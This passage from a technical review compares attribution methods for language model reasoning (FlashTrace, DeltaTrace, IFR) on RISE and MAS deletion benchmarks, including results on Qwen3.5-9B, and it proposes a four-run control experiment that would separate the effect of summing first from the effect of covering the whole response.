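Liang and colleagues provide a second outside comparison, on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. Their RISE and MAS scores for FlashTrace and the older methods match the published ones to three decimal places. They also report that the released test adds up the log-probabilities of the whole response and rescales the sum to run from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully masked one. This explains the surprisingly high RISE scores for long MATH solutions.

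DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The largest improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH, where RISE fell from 0.349 to 0.232. FlashTrace had the lowest RISE on the three tasks that require several keys.

DeltaTrace was also about as fast as FlashTrace with one hop. On 16 examples, it took 11.40 seconds in total, compared with 12.16 for FlashTrace, and its peak memory was 18.76 GB, compared with 21.49 GB. DeltaTrace's scores are linear in the target, so fast span attribution can avoid the errors that come from summing vectors before computing a nonlinear score.

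However, the test suits DeltaTrace unusually well. DeltaTrace compares a run with the sources intact to one with them fully masked. These are the two ends of the deletion curve, and both the method and the test target the same full response. A test that masked attention instead of replacing tokens would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on this match.

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with layers that keep a running memory. DeltaTrace scored better than FlashTrace on RISE in nine of 13 tasks and on MAS in 12. This result is weaker evidence against FlashTrace, because the FlashTrace package's documentation lists only Qwen2, Qwen3 and Llama as validated model families.

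### The missing control

No published experiment separates the effect of summing first from the effect of covering more of the output. Doing so would take four runs on the same examples, all without hops:

| Text explained | Loop over tokens | Sum first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | IFR, averaged over the answer | FlashTrace on the answer |
| Reasoning and answer | IFR, averaged over the whole response | FlashTrace on the whole response |

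The deletion test would measure the probability of the whole response each time. Comparing the columns would show the effect of summing, and comparing the rows would show the effect of covering the reasoning. If IFR did as well as FlashTrace in the bottom row, its disadvantage in the published benchmarks would be largely due to explaining only the answer. Both programs would have to combine heads and layers in the same way, or those choices would affect the result too.

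Tang and colleagues used a similar design for recursion over conversation turns, running the same base method with and without the recursion. A researcher could then add hops to all four runs as a separate step.

Even the exhaustive rollout in this experiment takes under 20 minutes for 100 MoreHopQA questions, at 11.2 seconds per example. The *FlashTrace* package already provides much of the necessary code. It lets users select the answer and reasoning spans separately, and it offers two IFR options as well as the full method.

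The examples should include long responses, since cancellation and shared directions matter more as the span grows. Pan and colleagues grouped examples by reasoning length and found that FlashTrace's MAS stayed stable and better than that of the other methods. But the other methods were used to explain only the answer, which becomes a smaller part of the response as the reasoning gets longer. If the loop and the sum were applied to the same long spans and the gap between them widened with length, that would be good evidence that summing loses information.
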